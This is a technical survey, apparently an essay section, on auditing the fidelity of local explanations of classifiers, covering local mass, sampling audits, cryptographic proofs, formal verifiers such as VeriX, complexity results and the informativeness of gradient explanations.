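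A ball cuts a round patch, called a spherical cap, from each sphere it meets. The three caps are centred in the same direction and, because the spheres are very close together, are usually almost equal in size. A line outward from the origin then passes through points labelled $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. A linear classifier changes its output at a flat boundary, which the line crosses at most once, so it mislabels at least one of the three points. A ball centred near the origin can contain most of the inner two spheres and little of the outer one, but then the classifier mislabels about half of the ball's points. The classifier can mislabel less than a third of the points only if the ball contains almost nothing but a small piece of the outer sphere.

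The published proof mistakenly uses $3^{1-d}$ as an upper bound on the fraction of a sphere covered by a cap extending 60° from its centre, but the inequality it cites gives a lower bound. In ten dimensions such a cap covers 5.9% of the sphere, while $3^{-9}$ is about 0.005%. The theorem is still true. If a ball has a local mass of at least $3^{1-d}$, its largest cap extends at least 19.5° from the centre. At that size, for $d \ge 5$, fewer than 1% of the lines through the caps meet only one sphere. The argument about the three labels therefore applies to nearly all the lines, and the local loss is about 1/3 or more.

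The table converts the limit on local mass into audit sizes. The last column uses the upper bound with both tolerances at 0.02 and $\gamma = \delta = 5\%$.

| d | Largest local mass | Decisions per point in the region | Decisions for 1,060 points in the region | Enough for the full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 × 10^-5 | 19,683 | 21 million | 3 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 8.6 × 10^-10 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2 × 10^17 |
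| 100 | 5.8 × 10^-48 | 1.7 × 10^47 | 1.8 × 10^50 | 3 × 10^55 |

The lower bound also becomes large at these localities. It implies that some audits are impossible even with 790,000 decisions for $d = 20$, and even with $9 \times 10^{37}$ decisions for $d = 100$.

In this example, accurate regions are even smaller than the theorem requires. A constant surrogate that makes no errors can cover only the part of the outer sphere that a plane cuts off without touching the middle sphere. For $d = 10$, that part holds a fraction of about $10^{-25}$ of the data.

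This is because the spheres are extremely close together. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg set $\beta = 1/(3584d^2)$ and $\alpha = 1/(3670016d^4)$. For $d = 10$, the inner gap $\alpha$ is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, and storing a point's coordinates as 32-bit numbers typically moves the point further than that. Few real classifiers have to separate classes that are so close everywhere. The example also depends on the choice of surrogate, since a single rule based on distance from the origin would describe the classifier perfectly.

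Having many features does not guarantee tiny regions either. If the same spheres lay in a 13-dimensional subspace of a 784-pixel image space, where 13 is the highest neighbour-based estimate of MNIST's intrinsic dimension, the limit on local mass would be $3^{-12}$, or one in 531,441. An audit would still be difficult at that limit, but it would be impossible at $3^{-783}$, the limit for spheres that span all 784 dimensions.

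### How small real regions are

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions are tiny for real images, but they do not measure any. They point out that a SmoothGrad map often closely resembles the image it explains, so the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on other natural images, and they say the same of LIME. Anchors builds its regions by superimposing parts of the original image on other pictures, and almost no natural image looks like the result. These arguments are plausible, but gradient explanations don't come with a radius, so their locality is undefined until somebody chooses one. A lender or laboratory that stated its regions could measure their local mass by counting how many held-out inputs fall inside each.

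Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, report such counts for a 38-year-old farm worker in the Adult census dataset. An ensemble of decision trees predicted that this person's income was at most $50,000. They ran Anchors with two precision thresholds and counted the test records that satisfied each resulting rule.

| Precision threshold | Test records satisfying the rule | Records with the same prediction | Local loss |
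|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7,438 | 7,049 | 5.2% |
| 0.95 | 1,690 | 1,655 | 2.1% |

The Adult dataset has 48,842 records. If the test set was a third of them, as in another experiment in the same paper, the local masses are about 46% and 10%. An auditor would then need only about 10,000 published decisions to find 1,060 people who satisfy the narrower rule.

These regions are for one record, so they don't establish $\lambda$, and the model is not a neural network. But the regions contradict Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's broadest conclusion, that groups of users can never audit explanations. Elsewhere in their paper, they accept that Anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features.

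### Comparing people who received the same explanation

Dasgupta and colleagues also propose an audit that doesn't use regions. They define the consistency of an explanation as the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. If a classifier labels a picture "savannah" because it "contains a zebra", every other picture with that explanation should be labelled savannah too. A second measure, sufficiency, is the same probability taken over all pictures that contain a zebra, including those for which the explainer gave a different reason. For a rule such as an anchor, sufficiency is 1 minus the local loss.

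Checking sufficiency uses more of the data. 1,690 test records satisfied the farm worker's narrow rule, but only 53 received exactly the same rule.

To estimate consistency, Dasgupta and colleagues take each input in the sample, calculate how many of the others with the same explanation share its prediction, and average these shares. An input whose explanation nobody else received counts as zero. If $p(\pi)$ is the share of inputs that receive explanation $\pi$, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

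$$\frac4n + \Big(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)p(\pi)}\Big)^2.$$

The sum bounds the underestimate caused by explanations that appear only once. With 2,048 equally common explanations, this bound falls to 0.1 at about 4,700 inputs. This agrees well with an experiment on Adult in which a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both model and explanation. The true consistency was 1, and the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 records. When all explanations are equally common, their number plays the same role as $1/\lambda$ in the audit of regions.

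The method fails if explanations never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues tested an explainer for film reviews that highlighted every word. The explainer's consistency is 1 by definition, but the estimate was 0. SHAP's consistency is also 1, because inputs with identical SHAP values must have the same output, but the estimate on Adult was 0.02. Rounding the SHAP values at two levels raised the estimate to 0.11 and 0.95, because rounded values repeat more often. No estimator can solve this problem in general. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that there are two explainers, with consistencies of 1 and 0.5, that give the same explanations on every finite sample.

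Regions avoid this problem, because other applicants can fall inside a letter's box even if their own letters are all different. But auditors can't check a letter in either way if it doesn't state its region, because they don't know which other applicants it applies to.

An audit's result also applies only to the population its data came from. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult dataset into two groups with different proportions of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885).

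### Giving the auditor access to the network

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Direct queries remove the dependence on $\lambda$, because the auditor can place as many test points in a region as necessary, however small the region is. About 5,500 queries per explanation are enough to distinguish a local loss of 2.5% from one of 7.5% with an error probability of 0.1%. Testing 1,060 randomly chosen explanations therefore takes just under six million queries.

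But if a region is so small that no real applicant falls into it, queries can only measure fidelity on invented ones.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that shifts most of the auditor's work to the untrusted model owner. To settle a statistical question with a gap of $g$ between the possible answers, the auditor sends the owner on the order of $1/g^2$ records but evaluates the model on only about $1/g$ of them. For $g = 0.05$, that is 400 records and 20 evaluations, up to constants. If the records come from a generator whose random input the auditor can choose, about $1/g$ calls to it replace the larger sample. An auditor who wants real applicants from a small region still has to find them.

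Auditors can also be given more than query access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) orders levels of access from the model's prediction to its raw score and then its hidden layers, beginning with those nearest the output. The paper simulates audits by training a separate neural network on this information, and varies the level of access, the number of queries and the size of that network. In one case study, the audit tests whether a language model's reply is a lie, using 100 to 3,000 queries per model. The same design could measure the extent to which access to hidden layers reduces the number of queries needed to check an explanation.

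### Proving that the explanation was computed as stated

Lenders may refuse such access to protect a valuable model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography instead. Its system addresses two ways a lender could cheat, either by using one network for decisions and another for explanations or by deviating from the stated explanation algorithm.

The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the network's weights. The commitment hides the weights but prevents the lender from changing them later without detection. The lender can either publish the settings of the explanation algorithm or commit to them in the same way. The network's architecture is public.

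Each applicant then receives a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a short file that lets the recipient verify a computation without seeing the secret data it used. Here the proof shows that LIME produces this explanation when run on the committed network with the committed settings. Each applicant can check their own letter without collecting anyone else's, so the scarcity of data in small regions no longer matters.

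Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation to generate, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating all of LIME's work inside the proof. LIME's coefficients solve an optimisation problem, and verifying that a solution is optimal takes less computation than finding it. The researchers also tested simpler versions of LIME that draw samples uniformly instead of from a normal distribution, or weight all samples equally. These versions needed less computation, and their fidelity was similar on most of the data. On the dataset with the most features, normally distributed samples worked slightly better.

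The experiments used two-layer networks on three tabular datasets, Adult and two about credit. On a server with 64 processors, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof file was no larger than 13 kilobytes. At 1.5 minutes each, generating proofs for 1,000 letters would take the server 25 hours. That is practical for loans, but the experiments don't show how long a proof would take for a large image network.

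A valid proof doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Tabular LIME can give unequal coefficients to equally important features, and a lender could still prove that LIME had computed those coefficients. The proof also doesn't show that the lender chose sensible settings, such as a suitable width for LIME's weighting. Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity separately, by comparing the predictions of LIME's formula with the network's predictions near each input.

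In principle, the lender could prove the result of a fidelity check as well. After the lender had committed to the network and the explanation, the applicant or a public source of randomness would choose 1,060 test points. The lender would then prove the network's output at each point, and the applicant could calculate the local loss without seeing the weights.

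## Proving fidelity over a whole region

The average error over sampled points can be low even if the surrogate fails badly in a small part of the region. To promise that the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, a lender has to rule out a larger error at every point in the region.

### Why queries alone are expensive

Take a cube of half-width $r$ around $x$ and a constant surrogate $c$. An auditor knows the Lipschitz constant $L$ in the largest-coordinate norm, queries the network at many points and gets the answer $c$ every time. The cube has room for $\lfloor Lr/\varepsilon\rfloor^d$ separate bumps of height $\varepsilon$, like those in the packing argument. If one of their cells contains no query, a network with a bump there and the value $c$ everywhere else would have given the same answers. To certify an error below $\varepsilon$, the auditor therefore needs at least

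$$\left\lfloor \frac{Lr}{\varepsilon}\right\rfloor^d$$

queries. Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers doesn't help, because all the answers are the same. Random queries don't help either. If the bump is in a randomly chosen cell, $n$ queries find it with probability at most $n$ divided by the number of cells.

When $Lr/\varepsilon$ is a whole number, this many queries is also enough to keep the error at or below $\varepsilon$, with one at the centre of each cell, as in the grid of constants.

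The number of queries needed rises steeply with the cube's half-width. For $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a cube of half-width 0.1 needs one query, whatever the number of features. A cube of half-width 0.2 needs $2^d$ queries for $d$ features, which is 1,024 for ten and about $10^{236}$ for 784. If the surrogate is linear with slope $a$, the bumps can have a slope of at most $L-a$, so $L-a$ replaces $L$ in the lower bound.

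Finding the largest region on which a surrogate is accurate is harder than checking a given region. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, prove that with $d$ features, an algorithm needs on the order of $\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ evaluations in the worst case to find the largest error-free box, even approximately. Their proof uses that many possible error patterns, each with a different largest box, and one evaluation can rule out at most one of them. They conclude that the task is infeasible for 10 to 30 features. That is too strong at the lower end, since the formula gives only 252 evaluations for 10 features, compared with 155 million for 30.

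### A small network by hand

Someone who has the weights doesn't need to search for bumps, because the weights determine which neurons can switch on within the region. Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

$$f(z) = \sigma(z_1 - z_2) + \sigma(z_1 + z_2),$$

on the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1. The surrogate is $g(z) = z_1 + 0.5$, and the task is to bound $f - g$ over the whole box.

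The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. Both $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and $f$ lies between 0 and 4. The surrogate $g$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the intervals puts $f-g$ between −1.5 and 4.5. This bound is valid, but it is loose because the calculation ignores that both units and the surrogate depend on the same $z_1$.

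Bounding each unit by straight lines keeps track of this dependence. For $t$ between −2 and 2,

$$\frac t2 \;\le\; \sigma(t) \;\le\; 1 + \frac t2.$$

Adding these bounds for the two units cancels $z_2$ and gives $z_1 \le f(z) \le z_1 + 2$, so $f - g$ is between −0.5 and 1.5.

To get the exact answer, we split the box according to which units are on. The network is linear in each case.

| First unit | Second unit | $f(z)$ | $f(z)-g(z)$ | Range |
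|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2z_1$ | $z_1 - 0.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| on | off | $z_1 - z_2$ | $-z_2 - 0.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| off | on | $z_1 + z_2$ | $z_2 - 0.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| off | off | 0 | $-z_1 - 0.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The worst-case error is therefore exactly 0.5. No linear surrogate does better, by the three-point argument at $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, where $f$ equals 0, 0 and 2.

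A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ cases. Practical verifiers use linear bounds to settle most of the region and split cases only where the bounds are too loose. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, which uses bounds on every neuron, as the state of the art. Verification is still NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

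A standard verifier can check a linear surrogate without modification. Since $t = \sigma(t) - \sigma(-t)$, a ReLU network can pass $g$ through its layers and subtract it at the end. The verifier then has to prove that the combined network's output never exceeds $\varepsilon$ and never falls below $-\varepsilon$.

### Four methods that state a region

Havasi and colleagues compute their guarantee regions using only queries to the model. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) do the same for the trust regions they propose in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. Two other methods use the network's weights. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) introduced VeriX in *VERIX*, and Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) compute what they call space explanations in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*.

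| Method | Input besides $x$ | Guarantee | What it covers | Large test case | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee regions | Queries, a surrogate, feature ranges | 99% of the box, with 99% confidence | Agreement with the surrogate | Random forest, 30 features | 15 seconds to 10 minutes for 30 synthetic features |
| Trust regions | Queries, a surrogate, a fidelity threshold | Probabilistic | Fidelity above the threshold | ResNet50 on ImageNet | 88 seconds for 10,000 synthetic features |
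| VeriX | Weights, a radius | Certain | Unchanged label | Two layers of 50 neurons, 2,500 inputs | One solver call per feature |
| Space explanations | Weights, feature ranges | Certain | Unchanged label | 200 hidden neurons, 784 inputs | One solver call, about 10 seconds |

None of the four, as tested, proves with certainty that a linear formula matches the network.

### Regions found by sampling

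Havasi and colleagues' algorithm builds a guarantee region by first looking for a safe range for each feature alone, with the others fixed at $x$. It then merges features into larger groups and searches only within the ranges found for the smaller groups. At each step it samples points, finds a large box that contains no known failures, and tests that box on fresh points. If any of these points fails, it searches for another box. Passing a test at the 99% levels takes at least 459 faithful points in a row, because $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. Each successive test is stricter, which keeps the overall confidence at 99%.

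The resulting boxes are large. For linear surrogates on breast cancer data with 30 features, the typical volume was about $10^{20.9}$ in standardised units, or about five standard deviations per feature. Boxes grown outwards from $x$ until they failed reached $10^{6.2}$, or about 1.6 standard deviations per feature. But the criterion was lenient, because a surrogate counted as faithful if it predicted the same class as the model, even if its confidence was far off. The main experiments used random forests, and neural networks appeared only in an appendix.

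Another experiment shows how a region can expose a false explanation. Havasi and colleagues took surrogates that gave an important feature a weight of zero and computed boxes for two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. The boxes were much shorter along that feature for the model that used it. An applicant told by letter that income is irrelevant could check the income range in the same way.

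The guarantee still allows errors, and they occurred in a test on a synthetic problem with 30 features. The largest error-free box in that problem has a volume of $10^{22.2}$. With typical settings, the algorithm returned boxes of about $10^{23.6}$, roughly 25 times larger, so they must have contained errors. These were in the corners, as they were for the bowl-shaped function. Havasi and colleagues report that their boxes are usually faithful on about 99.99% of their volume, which is a good average but doesn't bound the worst case.

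Dhurandhar and colleagues look for the largest cube around $x$ on which an explanation's fidelity stays above a threshold, 0.75 in their main experiments. Their algorithm doubles the cube when it finds no point below the threshold and shrinks it when it finds one. It tests ten sizes, with up to 10,000 queries each. One version samples evenly, and the most elaborate one concentrates its queries around the points with the lowest fidelity so far.

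For even sampling, they prove that $Q$ queries come within $\varepsilon$ of the true minimum fidelity with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-QF},$$

where $F$ is the share of the region whose fidelity is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. If $F$ is one in a million, 10,000 queries give a guarantee of only 1%, and it takes 4.6 million to reach 99%. Nobody knows $F$ in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they sampled. This is circular for exactly the errors that matter most, because a bump that the queries missed is also missing from the estimate.

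The method mostly did well on a synthetic function with a known answer. With 10,000 features, the adaptive version found a half-width of 0.000094, close to the correct value of 0.0001. A general-purpose optimiser needed over an hour to do about as well. With ten features, however, one version returned an average half-width of 0.117 even at the largest budget, when the correct value was 0.1. A cube of that size has almost five times the correct volume.

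The regions for real images were tiny. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, they were cubes with half-widths of around $10^{-5}$ or smaller. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so no other stored image lies inside such a cube. This supports Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's suspicion that explanations of image classifiers have almost no local mass, at least for cubes and this threshold.

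On HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, the regions were more useful. Dhurandhar and colleagues cut LIME's queries by about 80% by reusing explanations within them. They counted an applicant as covered if the most important 60% of features fell inside the cube, even if the rest did not, so some reused explanations had no guarantee. For one applicant, LIME's formula missed the threshold even at the applicant's own data, so it had no region.

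### Regions proved from the weights

VeriX looks for a set of features that, when held at their values in $x$, keep the network's label the same even if all the others move by up to a chosen radius. The algorithm goes through the features one at a time, using a solver to check whether the label could change if the current feature were allowed to vary along with those already freed. If the solver proves that the label can't change, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the solver returns an input with a different label as a counterexample, and the algorithm adds the feature to the explanation.

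The procedure takes two steps on the two-unit network. Suppose the network approves applicants with $f \ge 0.5$, the applicant is at $(0.5, 0)$ with a score of 1, and the radius is 0.5. Releasing $z_1$ lets the score drop to 0, so $z_1$ must stay fixed. With $z_1$ fixed at 0.5, changing $z_2$ by up to 0.5 leaves the score at 1. The explanation is therefore "$z_1 = 0.5$", and the region is a line segment.

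A segment has no area. More generally, if an explanation fixes any continuous feature at an exact value, its region has zero volume, and almost no other applicant falls inside. Explanations for images can also be surprising. In an MNIST example from Wu and colleagues, the explanation of a handwritten "2" contains background pixels as well as pixels of the digit, because whitening some of the background pixels might turn the "2" into a "0" or a "3".

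The order in which VeriX tries features affects the explanation's size. Wu and colleagues start with the features to which the output is least sensitive, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. A successor, VeriX+, tries to release whole blocks of features with a single solver call. When Refaeli and colleagues ran it on networks for the Adult census data, which has 14 features, it finished 7,562 of 9,769 cases in the available time, with a median time of 332 seconds.

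Labbaf and colleagues get regions with positive volume from the solver's proof. They give the solver a formula stating that the input equals $x$ and the network assigns it some other class, and the solver proves that this formula is contradictory. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the input, and every input that meets this condition receives the same label as $x$. The condition can relate features to each other, such as age to cholesterol, which a box cannot do.

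The time needed for a single explanation was short, but the explanations were long.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Inequalities | Time | Inequalities after full simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk, 13 features | 50 | 51 | 0.04 s | 3.8 (17 s) |
| Obesity level, 15 features | 40 | 46 | 0.3 s | timed out |
| MNIST, 784 features | 200 | 209 | 10 s | timed out |

These are averages for one variant of interpolation, with a limit of two hours for each dataset. Another variant usually returned only the point $x$, and a third produced over 67,000 inequalities for MNIST. In the table, the number of inequalities is almost exactly the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes. Fixing every neuron's on/off state and ruling out each rival would take that many inequalities, so the unsimplified explanations may do little more than describe a linear piece. Labbaf and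 colleagues compare regions using two-dimensional projections and subset tests, not volume or local mass, so it's unclear how many real patients an explanation covers.

In a comparison on resized MNIST images, the time to compute space explanations stayed fairly stable as the number of pixels grew, while VeriX slowed down sharply because it calls the solver once per pixel. Adding layers to the network slowed space explanations more than it slowed VeriX.

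### A proved label is a constant surrogate

A guarantee that the label never changes across a region also guarantees that the constant surrogate "approve" is faithful there. Dhurandhar and colleagues likewise describe proofs of robustness as the special case of a constant explanation. Such a guarantee does not establish that a linear formula is faithful on the same region.

In the two-unit network, every input with $z_1$ between 0.25 and 1 and $z_2$ between −0.25 and 0.25 gets an approval, because the score there is $2z_1$. The proof of approval would still be valid if a letter falsely claimed that raising $z_1$ lowers the score. The version for scores has the same limitation. VeriX can prove that the output stays within $\delta$ of $f(x)$, but this only bounds the error of approximating the output by the constant $f(x)$.

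A proof about the linear formula can also guarantee some of the network's labels. If the loan letter's formula is within 0.03 of the network's score throughout the box, every applicant in the box whom the formula scores at 0.53 or higher is certain to be approved.

### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

A shorter explanation is easier to read, and for these methods it also covers a larger region because it fixes fewer features. Finding the shortest one is much harder than checking a given one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a label is NP-hard for decision trees and $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for neural networks. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that every response satisfies a condition?" Here the choice is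 which features to fix, and the responses are all the values the other features can take.

Finding an explanation can be hard even when it is allowed to be larger than necessary. Bassan and colleagues study explanations that only have to hold on a finite dataset. When the free features take their values from the data, the label must stay the same with at least a given probability. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for neural networks or tree ensembles can guarantee an explanation whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest, even if the dataset contains a single point.

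A short construction shows why. Let $x$ consist of $N$ ones, and let the single data point consist of $N$ zeros. Fixing a set of features at their values in $x$ then produces an input with ones in that set and zeros elsewhere. Take a logical formula with $n$ variables, and build a network that outputs 1 if the first $n$ entries satisfy the formula or if all $N$ entries are ones. The smallest explanation has at most $n$ features if the formula can be satisfied, and all $N$ otherwise. If $N > kn$, an algorithm that always came within a factor of $k$ of the smallest would therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem. Checking any proposed set, by contrast, takes one query.

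This theorem does not directly cover VeriX, whose guarantee holds for every value within a radius. Fixing another feature only shrinks that region and can't break the guarantee, so removing features one by one leads to a set from which no more can be removed. On a dataset, by contrast, fixing another feature can change the label back. Bassan and colleagues prove that in this setting even finding such an irreducible set is NP-hard for neural networks. The problem becomes easier if the requirement is averaged over all inputs. They give efficient algorithms for finding irreducible global explanations on a fixed dataset and, if the features are independent, ones within a constant factor of the smallest.

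The approximation theorems assume only P ≠ NP, and the query bound at the start of this section needs no complexity assumption because it only counts evaluations. None of these hardness theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

Under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, $\Sigma_2^P$-hardness implies that finding the smallest explanation takes more than polynomially many verification queries in the worst case. Refaeli and colleagues infer that it takes exponentially many, but this requires a stronger assumption that also excludes numbers such as $2^{\sqrt n}$, which is neither polynomial nor exponential in the usual sense.

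### Additive networks

In an additive network, each feature's effect on the score can be verified separately. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a label when held fixed. For each feature, the method computes how far the score can fall if only that feature varies within the radius. The total possible fall is the sum of these amounts, so the best strategy is to let the features with the smallest falls vary first.

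Suppose an applicant's score is 0.10 above the threshold, and the four features can lower it by 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09. Releasing the first three uses 0.09 of the margin, so the explanation needs only the fourth. A procedure that released the fourth feature first would have only 0.01 of the margin left and would have to keep the other three, giving an explanation that is irreducible but three times as long.

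A verifier can usually give only bounds on each fall, so Bassan and colleagues tighten the bounds until the order of the features is clear. This requires verifying many small one-input networks, but a binary search then finds the explanation with a logarithmic number of queries to the full network. On breast cancer data, the explanations had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds, compared with over 16 features and about 635 seconds for procedures that remove one feature at a time. On HELOC, the explanations had 5.6 features, compared with 9.5 or 15.6 for those procedures, but took 318 seconds rather than 250 or 146.

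They also replaced each verification with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took about five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on a credit dataset and 25% on HELOC. One likely reason is that the smallest explanation uses almost the entire margin, so slightly underestimating one feature's effect can make it fail.

Refaeli and colleagues allow for interactions between features by using components that depend on several features. They prove that finding the smallest explanation then becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even if a fixed constant bounds the number of features per component. They also describe two ways to avoid this difficulty.

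The first approach is to require a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if a shared feature takes a different value in each component, whichever is worst for that component. In the paper's example, two components share one free feature. When it is 0 they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the label doesn't change. The stronger guarantee still fails, because it must also cover the case where both components contribute −2, a total of −4 that no real input produces. Explanations that meet the stronger guarantee are valid, but can contain more features than necessary.

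The second way is to train networks in which interacting features form small separate groups. Treating each group as one component yields the smallest explanation under the ordinary guarantee. The table compares this method with removing features one at a time, either in a fixed order or in order of sensitivity, on the same networks with pairwise interactions. Explanation sizes are averages, given as a share of all features.

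| Dataset | Features | Size, smallest | Size, fixed / sensitivity order | Time, smallest | Time, fixed / sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 15.7% | 16.9% / 15.8% | 50 s | 10 s / 10 s |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 18.9% | 24.5% / 24.9% | 183 s | 921 s / 1,445 s |
| Adult | 14 | 19.5% | 25.7% / 23.7% | 867 s | 1,070 s / 1,090 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 31.3% | 66.3% / 54.8% | 216 s | 3,064 s / 1,620 s |
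| HELOC | 22 | 21.1% | 55.2% / 62.3% | 710 s | 2,991 s / 3,216 s |

Under the stronger guarantee, which works for networks with all pairwise interactions, the algorithm solved 199 of 200 cases on German Credit and 9,665 of 9,769 on Adult. Removing features in a fixed order finished only four of the 200 German Credit cases. But the algorithm's explanations were sometimes longer. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, they contained 51% of the features on average, compared with 40% when features were removed in order of sensitivity.

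All these results use a radius of 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for continuous features. Refaeli and colleagues repeated the heart disease experiment under the stronger guarantee, but let continuous features take any value in the range of the training data. The average explanation grew from 29.1% to 61.2% of the 13 features, or from about four features to eight. The algorithm still solved 60 of 61 cases, and the average time rose from 131 to 303 seconds.

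The dataset has five continuous features. Refaeli and colleagues discuss only one certificate in detail, for the small radius, and all five features it lists are categorical. The increase of about four features suggests that most of the continuous ones matter once they can take any value. A guarantee for the whole input space is possible here, but it covers only patients who match on about eight of 13 measurements.

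Larger interactions are a more serious obstacle. On a bike rental dataset, networks with interactions among up to four features were slightly more accurate than those with pairs (93.0% versus 91.6%), but the algorithm produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 32% of inputs. With pairs or triples, it did so for essentially all inputs.

These certificates again concern labels, but additivity would make a proof for a linear formula just as easy. If $f$ is additive and $g$ has slopes $a_j$, then $f - g$ is a constant plus the sum of the one-feature functions $f_j(z_j) - a_jz_j$. On a box, the maximum of this sum is the sum of the maxima, and the same holds for the minima, so the verifier only has to solve one-dimensional problems.

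In the loan network, the debt terms cancel and the income term is $-0.03u^2$, which lies between −0.03 and 0 on the box. This proves the letter's margin of 0.03. An auditor without the weights could bound the error by varying one feature at a time, if they knew that the network was additive and how steep each component could be. Checking a one-dimensional function for bumps takes far fewer points than checking the whole box.

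## Judging what a faithful explanation reveals about the network

A letter that only repeated the applicant's score of 0.42 would be perfectly faithful but useless. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call this the tautological explanation. They conclude that fidelity is too weak a standard and propose also judging an explanation by how far it narrows down what the network could be. The results below follow the September 2025 version of the paper. A later version has a different title.

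### Counting what remains possible

The definition starts from a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the reader already knows to contain the network $f$. Learning the prediction at $x_0$ reduces this class to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, the functions $h$ in $\mathcal F$ with $h(x_0)=f(x_0)$. Learning the explanation reduces it further to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the functions in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ for which the same explanation would be correct.

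Ruling out a few functions isn't enough. A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Reporting that zero rules out only the trees with a split exactly at $x_0$. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the remaining class is less complex:

$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes as the ability of a class to fit random labels. To compute it, draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$, label each $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class that best matches the labels. The complexity is the average quality of this best match:

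$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the label of $x_i$.

Two inputs have four equally likely pairs of labels. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average. If the class contains only "approve everyone" ($+1$) and "refuse everyone" ($-1$), the best match is 1 when the two labels are the same and 0 when they differ, so the complexity is 1/2. A class with a function for every pair of labels has complexity 1.

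Now suppose the applicant knows that the score is linear in income, equals 0.42 at $u=0$, and has a slope between −0.1 and 0.1. If $u$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the complexity for $n=1$ is 0.05, which is $0.1$ times the average of $|u|$. Once the slope is reported, only one function remains possible, so the complexity drops to 0. Gradients are as informative as possible here because the class is so simple.

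### Why a gradient can reveal nothing

For the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is not informative. The proof modifies a function so close to $x_0$ that no sample point is affected:

1. Draw the $n$ inputs and their labels. With probability 1, none of the inputs is exactly $x_0$.
2. Take any function $\varphi$ in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, however well it matches the labels.
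3. Choose a radius $\rho$ so small that the ball around $x_0$ contains none of the $n$ inputs.
4. Inside the ball, add $v\cdot(x-x_0)\,b(\|x-x_0\|/\rho)$ to $\varphi$. Here $v$ is the reported gradient minus $\varphi$'s own gradient at $x_0$, and $b$ is a smooth function that equals 1 near 0 and falls to 0 at 1.

The new function has the reported gradient at $x_0$ and the same values as $\varphi$ at $x_0$ and all $n$ inputs. It differs from $\varphi$ by at most $\|v\|\rho$, so a small enough $\rho$ keeps its values between −1 and 1. (If $f(x_0)$ is 1 or −1, every candidate already has gradient zero there and needs no change.) So for every draw, the functions with the reported gradient can match the labels as well as the full set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ can, and the two complexities are equal.

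A network's score could fall by 0.10 for each further 10,000 euros of income, the opposite of what the loan letter reports. Changing its scores by at most 0.002, and only for incomes within 100 euros of the applicant's, would give it the reported slope at exactly 40,000 euros. The letter would then state the gradient correctly, but an applicant who came back with 50,000 euros would score 0.32. A thousand such letters would not reveal that the score generally falls with income, since the same change can be made around each of the thousand inputs.

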